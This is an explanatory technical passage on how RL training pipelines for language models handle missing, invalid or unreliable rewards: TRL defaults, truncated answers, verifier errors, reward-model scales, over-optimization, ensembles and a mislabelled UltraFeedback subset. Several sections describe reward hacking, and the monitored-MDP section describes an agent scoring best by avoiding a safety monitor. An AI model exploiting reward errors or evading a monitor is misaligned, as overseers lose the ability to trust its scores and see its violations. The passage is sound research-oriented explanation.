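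In TRL, a reward function can return `None`, Python's marker for an absent value, when it doesn't apply to an answer. The manual promises that the trainer will ignore these rewards. However, Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the source code as of April 2026, shows that this isn't always true. With the default settings, the program works as follows:

1. It converts each `None` to NaN.
2. If every reward function returned `None` for some answer, it logs a warning with one example.
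3. It adds up each answer's rewards and skips any NaN. If all of them are NaN, the total is 0.
4. It calculates the group's mean and standard deviation from these totals, including any such 0.

The promise holds when a reward function doesn't apply to any answer in the group and another function supplies the rewards. It doesn't hold when the only check on one answer fails, because the missing reward then becomes a 0 that affects the whole group.

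A default of 0 can even reward an unchecked answer. The manual's example for mixed tasks gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose three answers are wrong and the check on the fourth returns `None`. The totals are −1, −1, −1 and 0, and TRL's advantages are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +1.5. (TRL uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1, so its values differ slightly from those in the table above.) The trainer then makes the fourth answer more likely only because its check returned no result.

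TRL's `normalize_then_sum` option avoids this problem. It normalizes each reward function's scores separately, using the mean and standard deviation of the valid rewards only, and then adds up the results. An answer with no valid reward gets an advantage of 0. The option is meant for combining several kinds of reward, but it also masks invalid rewards when there is only one kind.

The manual's example for mixed tasks has a bug that produces empty rewards. The dataset labels its programming problems "code", but the programming reward function checks for "coding". The mathematics function rightly ignores these problems, so both functions return `None`. Every programming answer then gets a total reward of 0 and an advantage of 0, so the model trains on mathematics alone. The bug was still in the manual in late June 2026.

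Anyone who runs the example can find the bug from the warning or from the programming function's own average, which appears in the log as NaN. A developer who watches only the overall reward sees a plausible number, such as 0.2 if mathematics problems average 0.4 and make up half of the data.

This difference between the two averages also gives a simple estimate of coverage. TRL leaves missing values out of each function's own average but counts answers with no valid reward as 0 in the overall average. With a single reward function of weight 1,

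coverage = overall average / function's own average

If the logged average reward is 0.50 overall and 0.67 for the only reward function, about 75% of the answers had a valid reward (0.50 / 0.67). The formula doesn't work if the function's average is 0, and it is unreliable if the average is near 0, which is common when rewards are +1 and −1.

### Answers cut off by the length limit

During training, an answer that reaches the length limit usually has no final result to check, so the verifier gives it 0. As with memory limits in evaluation, the 0 is fair if the limit is part of the task. But developers often set the limit to save computing time, and the 0 then penalizes good reasoning that only needed more tokens.

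DAPO, a 2025 training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced overlong filtering, which removes cut-off answers from the update. Its developers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Plain GRPO scored 30%, and adding overlong filtering raised this to 36%. The gain is about two problems and comes from a single comparison of training runs, so other models or length limits might give different results.

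A common objection to masking is that it stops training the model to keep its answers short enough to finish. Suppose half of a model's answers hit the length limit, and 90% of the rest are correct. If the trainer ignores the cut-off answers entirely, the model appears to solve 90% of the problems when it solves only 45%.

TRL's masking option, `mask_truncated_completions`, keeps some of this pressure. It cancels the cut-off answer's own update but still counts its reward in the group's mean and standard deviation, like the third treatment in the table above. In that treatment, the advantages of A, B and C add up to +1, so on balance training makes the finished answers more likely, which leaves less probability for unfinished ones. When the program leaves D out entirely, the other three advantages add up to 0 and this effect disappears. The leftover 0 is an error if the verifier timed out,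 but if the answer rambled, it acts as a mild penalty that a developer may well want.

DAPO's developers also proposed a gradual penalty for length. TRL includes it as a ready-made reward function. With L_max as the maximum length and L_cache as the width of a buffer before it, the penalty for an answer of length y is

- 0 if y ≤ L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − y) / L_cache if y is inside the buffer
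- −1 if y > L_max

DAPO used a maximum of 20,480 tokens, with the last 4,096 of them as a buffer. An answer of 18,432 tokens ends halfway through the buffer and loses 0.5, so a correct answer of that length that would otherwise earn 1 gets 0.5. In the DAPO experiments, adding this penalty to a version that already had another improvement raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%.

The gradual penalty is easier to defend than a default of 0 because it is based on the answer's length, which the program measured. It doesn't depend on whether the unfinished reasoning was correct. But it also penalizes correct answers that need to be long.

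Developers can monitor how many answers finish, whichever rule they choose. TRL logs the share of answers cut off by the length limit. NeMo RL counts unfinished answers as 0 in its accuracy figure and separately reports the share that ended properly. If accuracy among finished answers rises while that share falls, the model may be learning to finish only the easy problems.

### Correct answers that verifiers reject

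A verifier can also run without error and still reject a correct answer, often because of the same parsing faults that distort evaluations. *TinyV* (2025) examined answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected in a large mathematics dataset and found that over 38% were correct. The main cause was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer, which the verifier's rules couldn't match.

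This 38% is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones. Suppose every answer the verifier accepts is correct. If it rejects 40 of 100 answers and 15 of those 40 are correct, it has rejected 15 of 75 correct answers, or 20%. If it rejects 80 and 30 of those are correct, it has rejected 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that a verifier rejects, therefore also depends on how many answers it accepts.

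The problem may also get worse during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based verifiers produce more false negatives when the model in training is stronger. A developer who checks the verifier only on the starting model could therefore underestimate its error rate later in training.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, gives a formula for their effect on GRPO. Write ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate and ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If a share p of the model's answers is correct, the average recorded reward is

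ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · p

A correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average, and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. Subtracting the group mean gives

- correct answer: J · (1 − p)
- wrong answer: −J · p

where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With a perfect verifier, J is 1. Verifier errors thus shrink the average signal but don't reverse it as long as J stays above 0. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the updates again but not their direction.

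If 10% of checks time out at random and the verifier is otherwise perfect, J is 0.9. Training can usually cope with a signal that is 10% weaker, so not every false zero needs urgent attention. But the formula assumes that all correct answers are equally likely to fail the check. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct decimal but rejects half of the correct fractions. A correct fraction then earns 0.5 on average and a correct decimal earns 1, so training makes the model use decimals more often. That may be harmless on a mathematics test, but the same process could teach a model to avoid exact answers or careful explanations.

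An overall error rate therefore gives developers limited help. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) argues that a rate of 6%, for example, shows that correct answers are being rejected but not which ones. Its audit rewrites a correct answer without changing its meaning, for instance by turning 1/2 into 0.5. If the verifier rejects the new version, that is a false negative, and no human judge has to confirm it. The audit likewise finds false positives by changing the answer's meaning and checking whether the verifier still accepts it.

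One verifier in the audit accepted whole numbers that were off by one whenever the answer was at least 10,000, but never below that. It allowed a fixed relative error, and a difference of 1 is a smaller fraction of a larger number. A model trained with this verifier could get full reward for miscounting any large set by one.

The audit also separates rejections from crashes. If a verifier crashes on a wrong answer and the program stores a score of 0, the verifier appears to have correctly rejected it. A verifier that crashed on every input would therefore appear to reject every wrong answer correctly.

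If the error rates are known, a developer can correct the rewards. A simple correction replaces each recorded reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

On average, this correction gives 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. But it has no effect in standard GRPO if the same error rates apply to the whole group, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. The correction can help only if the trainer skips the division or uses different error rates for different kinds of answer.

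A better verifier is a more direct solution. *TinyV* is a small language model that rechecks answers the rule-based verifier rejected. It raised pass rates on mathematics benchmarks by up to 10%. Since it can only overturn rejections, it lowers the false-negative rate but may accept more wrong answers.

This trade can look favourable. If a second check cuts ρ⁻ from 15% to 3% but raises ρ⁺ from 1% to 6%, J rises from 0.84 to 0.91. However, these rates may change during training, which rewards the model for finding answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that model-based verifiers were more accurate on fixed sets of answers but easier to exploit during training, which inflated the recorded rewards. It recommends rules where they work well, and a combination of rules and a model elsewhere.

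### Rewards that nobody observes

Reinforcement learning theory normally assumes that the learner sees every reward. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of repeated choice: in each state, an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The monitored version adds a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward:

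- observed reward = r, if the monitor reports it
- observed reward = ⊥, if it doesn't

The symbol ⊥ has no numerical value and means that the agent cannot see the reward. The true reward r still exists, and the agent's goal is to maximize the total true reward, including rewards it never sees. The monitor can also have its own costs and states. For instance, an agent may have to pay for a check or ask a person to watch.

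Treating ⊥ as 0 changes the problem and can change the best policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions. Suppose a model can solve problems by a short method or a long one. The long method is more accurate, but 40% of the checks on its answers time out, whether or not the answers are correct.

| | Short method | Long method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 80% |
| Checks that time out | 0% | 40% |
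| Average reward if wrong = 0 and timeout = 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Average reward if wrong = −1 and timeout = 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The trainer favours the short method if wrong answers earn 0 and the long method, which is better, if they earn −1. When every check works, the long method scores higher on both scales, averaging 0.80 against 0.60 on the first and 0.60 against 0.20 on the second. When rewards are missing, the result depends on where 0 falls on the scale.

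The effect is most dangerous when all the rewards are penalties. If an agent loses a point for each observed safety violation and earns 0 otherwise, it can get the best possible score by avoiding the monitor. An agent that treats ⊥ as unknown has no such reason to hide, because an unseen violation still counts against its goal.

If every kind of reward is visible at least some of the time, an agent can learn to estimate the hidden ones. In the example, a developer could rerun a random tenth of the timed-out checks without a time limit. If about 80% of those answers are correct, the long method's true average is about 0.80.

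If the rewards for timed-out answers are never visible, more training data won't show which method is better. The long method's observed successes make up 48% of its answers, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, a range that includes the short method's 60%. Choosing the short method is then a defensible precaution, and storing 0 for each timeout has the same effect when 0 is the lowest possible reward.

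For some tasks, a check can prove that an answer is wrong but never that it is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies such cases. A timetable that books one room twice is invalid, but one that passes every available check may still be bad. Suppose 50 of 100 timetables fail a check, and only 20 of the other 50 are good. Giving a reward of 1 to every timetable that didn't fail would reinforce 30 bad ones.

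Training only on the failures, as the paper's title suggests, avoids this mistake. But it can't teach the model to prefer the 20 good timetables to the 30 bad ones, since the checks don't distinguish them. When the requirements are hard to formalize, the researchers ask a language model to look for specific errors, because finding one is easier than confirming that a whole solution is correct. The language model can also reject valid solutions, so even its rejections are less certain than those of a program that finds a double booking.

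## Reward models outside their training data

Developers use reward models to judge qualities that a rule-based verifier can't check, such as whether a condolence letter is tactful. A verifier often crashes or times out on an answer it can't process, but a reward model still returns an ordinary-looking score.

### Why there is always a number

A typical reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of the next word. The network turns the prompt x and the response y into a list of numerical features h(x, y), multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results:

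r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

A reward model computes a score for any text, including a blank reply, a fragment of code or an essay in a language that no labeller could read. It has no output for "unknown", and it can't learn one from its training data, because every example is a pair of responses in which someone chose a winner.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that reward models that output a single score give no measure of uncertainty. Equal scores for two responses may mean that labellers split evenly over hundreds of similar pairs, or that nobody labelled a similar pair. A high score doesn't indicate confidence either. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a single reward can't be read as a probability, so developers who need probabilities must add a separate step to convert the scores. That step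 also needs labelled examples, so it is no more reliable than the reward model on unfamiliar text.

### Zero means something different for each prompt

When people prefer response a to response b, the training loss for that pair is

loss = log(1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a)))

Both responses answer the same prompt x, so adding a constant k(x) to both scores doesn't change the difference between them, even if the constant varies by prompt. The labels therefore contain no information about k(x). Two reward models can fit the data equally well even if one scores every answer to a given prompt 10 points higher than the other.

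Suppose a reward model gives these scores to three answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Poor answer | Fair answer | Good answer | Predicted chance that a score of 0 beats the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | −6 | −5 | −4 | 98% |
| Explain a medicine's side effects | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.7% |

If the connection to the reward model fails on a fourth answer and the software stores 0, that 0 is an excellent score for the poem and a terrible one for the medicine. GRPO measures each reward relative to its group, so the unscored poem gets an advantage of +1.65 and the good poem gets −0.11, and training makes the good poem slightly less likely. For the medicine, the unscored answer gets −1.60 and the good one gets +1.07.

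Filling the gap with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt (−5 for the poem and 4 for the medicine) is much safer, because the unscored answer then has an advantage of 0. But it adds a fourth value exactly at the mean, which shrinks the standard deviation and makes the other advantages about 15% larger than they would be if the program masked the unscored answer, leaving it out of the calculation.

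The same freedom makes average rewards hard to interpret. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that without a common reference point, the average reward can't consistently measure how hard a prompt is. So the poem's lower average in the table doesn't show that the model writes bad poems.

In practice, the constants carry some information. *Poolwise* (2026) studied pooling answers to many prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Subtracting a typical score for each prompt should have improved the selection if the constants carried no information. But on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, it lowered compliance among the selected answers by 6 to 11 percentage points. A likely reason is that the same network scores every prompt, so what it learns about good answers in general also influences the constants. They are therefore a rough guide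 to which prompts the model handles well, but 0 is still not a safe default.

Labels can also determine the constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. If people also compare a poem with an explanation of side effects, the difference between the two prompts' constants affects the loss. *WildReward* (2026) instead trains on ordered ratings on one scale for all prompts, so that a developer can set a single threshold for unacceptable answers.

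Even when a reward model is trained on comparisons across prompts, adding the same constant to all its scores leaves those comparisons unchanged, so researchers often set the constant by convention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting model's answers averaged 0. A score of 0 is then the starting model's average across all prompts, which may differ from its average on any one prompt.

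### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models score text that labellers have rarely or never seen. Ten leading open models each scored every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000, including words, parts of words, emoji, pieces of computer code and blank space.

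Every token got a score, on scales that had little in common:

| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Position of a default 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 3.5 | 8.8 standard deviations above the mean |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | −6.8 | 1.6 | 4.2 above |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 above |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 3.1 | 5.4 below |

A default score of 0 would beat nearly every possible answer under the Skywork model but would be among the worst scores under the QRM model. For Skywork, at most 1.3% of tokens can score as far above the mean as 0, whatever the shape of the distribution.

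The models differed in their rankings as well as their scales, and a difference in scale alone would have done no harm. Christian and colleagues had the models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts that internet users had also ranked by comparing pairs. The Kendall correlation between two models averaged 0.55, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. The correlation with the human ranking averaged only 0.29. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one put "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

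Two reward models from the same developer scored odd inputs very differently. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave its lowest mostly to pieces of code, with ".assertFalse" last at −11.43, but the word "homosexuals" was next to last at −11.31. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear mostly in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. If so, the models learned from labels on hostile sentences to give the names low scores, even though nobody had rejected the names by themselves.

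Where labels are missing, a reward model's scores seem to depend partly on its original training on ordinary text, before the preference training. Models built on the same base model ranked tokens more similarly, even after the researchers controlled for each model's score on a standard benchmark. Common words also tended to get higher scores. For the question about the worst thing ever, this held for eight of the ten models after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was.

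The study doesn't measure how often the scores are wrong. A very low score for a piece of code is correct, because code is a bad answer to the question. One-token answers are also unusual, and developers document their training data so poorly that outsiders can't tell exactly which tokens lacked labels. The disagreements are still strong evidence against treating reward models as interchangeable on such inputs, since the models can't all be right.

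The researchers also searched for the highest-scoring short sequences. For GRM-Gemma2-2B, the best single token was "LOVE", which scored 4.56. Adding asterisks on both sides, as in Markdown bold text, raised the score to 9.05. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people should prefer the version with asterisks 99% of the time, which is hard to believe.

### Why optimization finds the errors

Developers use reward models to choose answers, either by training a language model to write answers that score higher or by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favour answers whose scores are too high, so errors in a reward model matter more than they would if they stayed rare and random.

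Suppose 99% of a model's answers are ordinary, with true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% are strange and have a true quality of 0. The reward model has no labels for these, and it gives half of them +2 and half −2. The errors average out to zero, so a check on randomly chosen answers would find no bias, but every strange answer scored +2 beats all the ordinary ones.

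| Answers generated (n) | Chance of choosing a worthless answer with a false +2 | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.60 |
| 500 | 92% | 0.08 |

Quality first rises because the program has more good answers to choose from. It then falls because the program also has more chances to choose an answer that the reward model scores too highly. The average score of the chosen answer keeps rising even as quality falls.

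Errors that are equally large everywhere do less damage. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances V_q and V_e, each extra point of score brings V_q/(V_q + V_e) points of quality on average. With equal variances, that is half a point, so more selection still helps. Gao and colleagues use this result to argue that such noise can't explain the declines they measured. The declines must have another cause, such as larger errors on unusual answers.

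Their 2022 experiment was the first careful measurement of this over-optimization. Since human labels are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the role of the human judge. Gao and colleagues called it the gold model and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models on 90% of these, optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

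- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels both raised the gold score. But the gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment shows how far the proxy's score drifts from the gold model's, which may differ from how far it drifts from people's opinions.

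The problem also occurs in some newer methods that train the language model directly on preference labels, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality using GPT-4's judgments and found that these methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the number of labels. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers have standard deviation σ, a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, and people have labelled M comparisons. With a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

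σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, the labels limit the gain to 3.9. Multiplying the number of labels by 100 raises the limit only to 4.9. If K is above log(1 + 2pM) (7.6 in the first case), further optimization can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

The proof assumes that if an answer appears in no comparison, the best estimate of its reward is the overall average. Real reward models can do better by generalizing from similar answers, which the bound accounts for only crudely, through p. The formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with 300,000 comparisons, a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion.

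### Ensembles

One remedy is to lower the score when the evidence for it is weak:

cautious score = estimated reward − λ · uncertainty

A larger λ makes the selection more cautious. The difficult part is estimating the uncertainty, and an ensemble does so by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. Hahami and colleagues compare three common ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. They show that all three approximate a single formula,

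r̃ = −β · log(average of exp(−rᵢ/β))

where rᵢ is each member's score and a smaller β means more caution. As β grows, r̃ approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the minimum. For normally distributed scores it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight of ten members give a strange answer a score of 3 and the other two give it −1.

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
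| Mean | 2.2 |
| Full formula, β = 1 | 0.54 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance (matches β = 1) | 0.78 |
| Full formula, β = 0.25 | −0.60 |
| Mean − 2 × variance (matches β = 0.25) | −3.49 |
| Minimum | −1 |

The variance rule works acceptably with a small λ, but with λ = 2 it gives −3.49, far below any member's score. Small ensembles also estimate the variance badly. With five members, the estimate's typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small.

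The arbitrary zero also distorts measures of disagreement between ensemble members. If one member scores three answers −6, −5 and −4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, both rank the answers the same way, but the high variance between their scores looks like serious disagreement. Adjusting each member's overall mean and scale only partly fixes this, because each member's offset differs from prompt to prompt. Developers can subtract each member's average score for the prompt before comparing scores.

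### When every member is wrong

Members of an ensemble often learn from the same labels and start from the same or similar language models, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each member's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. For J members with equally large, independent individual errors,

- variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
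- average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The shared error appears only in the first formula. If an ensemble has five members, with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.25, the variance of its error is 1.05, but the members' disagreement is only 0.2. A developer who looks only at disagreement would think the scores were reliable.

No statistic computed from an ensemble's scores alone can detect an error that all its members share. If every member gives a blank answer a score of 3, the answer's true quality could be 3 with no shared error, or −3 with a shared error of +6. Both explanations produce the same scores, and Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds in general. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a test with known answers.

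In one audit, four ensemble members were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If all errors are equally large, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between any two members' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

Ensembles can still help. In a test with 32 candidate answers per school mathematics problem, averaging the scores of five members selected a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single member, though this difference could be chance. When Afrin and Shihab averaged the results over all possible choices of members and several numbers of candidates, five members beat one by 2.8 percentage points. No weighting scheme clearly beat the plain mean. The test used 120 problems and a very weak language model that solved only 3% of them per attempt, so the gains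 may not be the same size with stronger models.

### Models that output a variance

A reward model can also output a mean and a variance for each response, so developers don't need to train several models to estimate uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) extends the Bradley–Terry formula to do this and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward during reinforcement learning. In its experiments, this reduced reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the reward model, and improved the final language model.

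*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) modifies best-of-n sampling to choose the answer whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.1, and another has 2.4 with a standard error of 0.6. The 95% lower bounds are 2.0 − 1.64 × 0.1 = 1.84 and 2.4 − 1.64 × 0.6 = 1.42, so the method picks the first answer, although ordinary best-of-n would pick the second.

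A reward model's variance can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Labellers may disagree about a joke because tastes differ, and more labels won't change that. Or the training data may contain no similar jokes, in which case more labels would help. Only the second kind comes from missing data. According to *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, the variance in one influential design measures the first kind. A model with this design could give a very low variance to an answer unlike any in its training data. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* reports better detection of both kinds than earlier designs.

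However, the variance is also the output of a trained network, so it has the same weakness as the score. The network returns a variance for any text, and nothing forces it to be large where labels are missing. Developers can test this by giving the model inputs it has certainly never seen, such as scrambled text, and checking whether the variance rises.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate unfamiliarity more directly. They train a small network on typical answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts these features badly for unfamiliar answers, so its squared prediction error serves as the uncertainty in the formula above. The table gives the share of correct answers when Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, wrote up to 512 answers per problem.

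| Test | Reward alone, at its best n | Reward alone, n = 512 | Reward with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With the penalty, extra answers slightly improved results on GSM8K instead of worsening them. On the two harder tests, choosing answers by familiarity alone worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score, even though the small network had trained only on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, using the reward model to choose answers did more harm than good.

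Part of the gain may come from penalizing answers in the wrong format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The researchers think the penalty caught this answer because it didn't end in the required format. The penalty could also miss answers that the reward model has no labels for. The small network learns what the language model usually writes, so a common kind of answer that nobody labelled would escape the penalty.

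### What caution costs

Every method that penalizes uncertainty also penalizes good answers that happen to be new. Suppose a standard proof has an estimated reward of 2.0 and a variance of 0.04, while an original and better proof has an estimated reward of 3.0 and a variance of 1. If the penalty is λ times the variance, the original proof wins only when

3.0 − λ > 2.0 − 0.04λ

which means λ < 1.04. With λ = 2, the scores are 1.00 and 1.92, and the program throws away the better proof. During training the loss can compound, because a model that never earns reward for an unusual method will soon stop trying it, and labellers then never get the chance to rate one.

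Yu and colleagues argue that an earlier method, which keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the usual one, blocks answers that are better but slightly unusual. They argue that penalizing each answer separately does less harm. But their test problems each have a single correct result, so the tests offer little evidence about creative work or new scientific ideas. The method based on lower confidence bounds has a similar limit. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the best answers well, and the data are unlikely to cover a truly original answer.

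Caution is therefore easiest to justify when a bad answer does far more harm than a missed improvement. In other settings, developers can respond to a high but uncertain score by asking a person or a stronger AI judge to rate the answer. The new rating resolves the uncertainty about that answer and extends the reward model's training data to cover similar ones.

### Scorers that abstain

A scorer can also abstain when it is too uncertain. *SCOPE* (2026) does this for an AI judge that chooses between two answers. The judge gives a verdict only if its uncertainty is below a threshold, which the developer sets using comparisons that people have labelled. Suppose a judge is wrong on 150 of 1,000 such comparisons. If it gives a verdict only on the 600 where it is most certain and is wrong on 24 of those, its error rate falls from 15% to 4%, but it judges only 60% of the comparisons.

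SCOPE guarantees a chosen error rate, such as 5%, for the verdicts it does give. The guarantee holds for judges of any quality, but only if new comparisons resemble the labelled ones statistically. Inputs outside the training data break this condition, and optimization breaks it by changing the answers being judged.

A reward model could use the same rule, returning a score only when its uncertainty is low enough. The training program would then need to mask the abstentions, since storing them as 0 would again turn missing data into an arbitrary score. But if the model being trained learns to write answers that the reward model doesn't score, those answers are never penalized, so developers should track the share of abstentions and label a random sample of them.

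### Top scores for terrible answers

Some of the labels that reward models learn from are defaults or errors. UltraFeedback is a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 critiqued answers from other models and gave each one an overall score. In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the preferred answers by score and found that many answers scored 10 had highly negative critiques. According to the bug report *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), the lowest scores, of 1 or less, had turned into high ones such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5. The report doesn't identify the line of code that caused this.

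Argilla estimated that about 2,000 examples were faulty. One of its developers had used a language model to measure the tone of each critique and found about 1,800 records with a score of 10 and a negative critique. Those 1,800 records are about 3% of the dataset's roughly 63,000 prompts, but 18% of the roughly 10,000 whose best answer scored 9 or more. Within that group, scores and tone had a correlation of −0.60, so a higher score usually went with a worse critique.

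The count of 1,800 is probably too low, because the tone model also made mistakes. It rated one critique 99% positive even though the critique included the words "you provided no output", so the dataset may have recorded the answering model's blank answer as a perfect one.

Argilla had two main ways to repair the scores. Dropping the suspicious records would be masking, and dividing their scores by 10, as dvsrepo suggested, would be filling in. Suppose blank answers appear in 1,000 comparisons and deserve to lose all of them, but 600 labels are reversed. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives blank answers a lead of log(600/400) = +0.41 over typical answers. If a filter catches 540 of the 600 faulty labels, the results are

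| Repair | Wins for blank answers | Losses | Learned lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | +0.41 |
| Drop the 540 | 60 | 400 | −1.90 |
| Reverse the 540 | 60 | 940 | −2.75 |

Reversing the labels works better here because the developer knows the true value. It also keeps more examples of very bad answers, which a reward model needs in order to recognize them later. But dropping flagged answers is safer when the filter flags many good ones by mistake, because dropping a good answer only loses one label, while reversing its label creates a false one.

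Argilla chose a third option for the time being and replaced the overall score with the average of GPT-4's separate ratings. dvilasuero reports that this changed the preferred answer for about half of the prompts. The fault affected only about 3% of the prompts, so most of the changes must come from the new scoring method. A model trained on the new preferences beat one trained on the old ones, but because most of the changes came from the scoring method, we can learn little from this result about how much damage the fault had done.

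People also give default answers. A labeller who barely reads two long responses still has to choose one, and may pick the shorter or more familiar-looking one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry model can fit such habits perfectly, so a good fit to the labels doesn't prove that labellers compared the responses carefully. If the habit favours the worse response and outweighs the difference in quality that the labeller noticed, the label is the opposite of what careful reading would have produced. Letting labellers answer "can't tell" would keep some of these guesses out of the data.

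### Attributes that nobody rated

Some reward models predict separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Developers often train them on several datasets that cover different qualities. UltraFeedback, for example, has ratings for honesty, while NVIDIA's HelpSteer has ratings for verbosity but not honesty. The combined table has a gap wherever a dataset has no ratings for a quality.

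With masking, the training loss counts only the ratings that exist:

loss = Σ mₖ(sₖ − yₖ)² / Σ mₖ

Here sₖ is the model's score for quality k, yₖ is the human or AI rating, and mₖ is 1 if that rating exists and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose honesty is rated from 0 to 4, half of the ratings are missing at random, and the average rating is 3.

| Deserved rating | Learned with masking | Gaps filled with 0 | Gaps filled with the average |
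|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

Filling missing values with 0 makes every answer look dishonest. Filling them with the average gets the overall level right but halves the differences between answers, so the model underestimates how bad a dishonest answer is.

Masking is clearly better in this example, but gaps in real data are rarely random. If all the programming answers come from a dataset without honesty ratings, filling the missing ratings with 0 trains the model to score code as dishonest. Masking avoids this, but the model will still give every program an honesty score, despite having trained on no honesty ratings for code. Developers can mark these scores as unsupported or collect a few hundred honesty ratings for code to check them.

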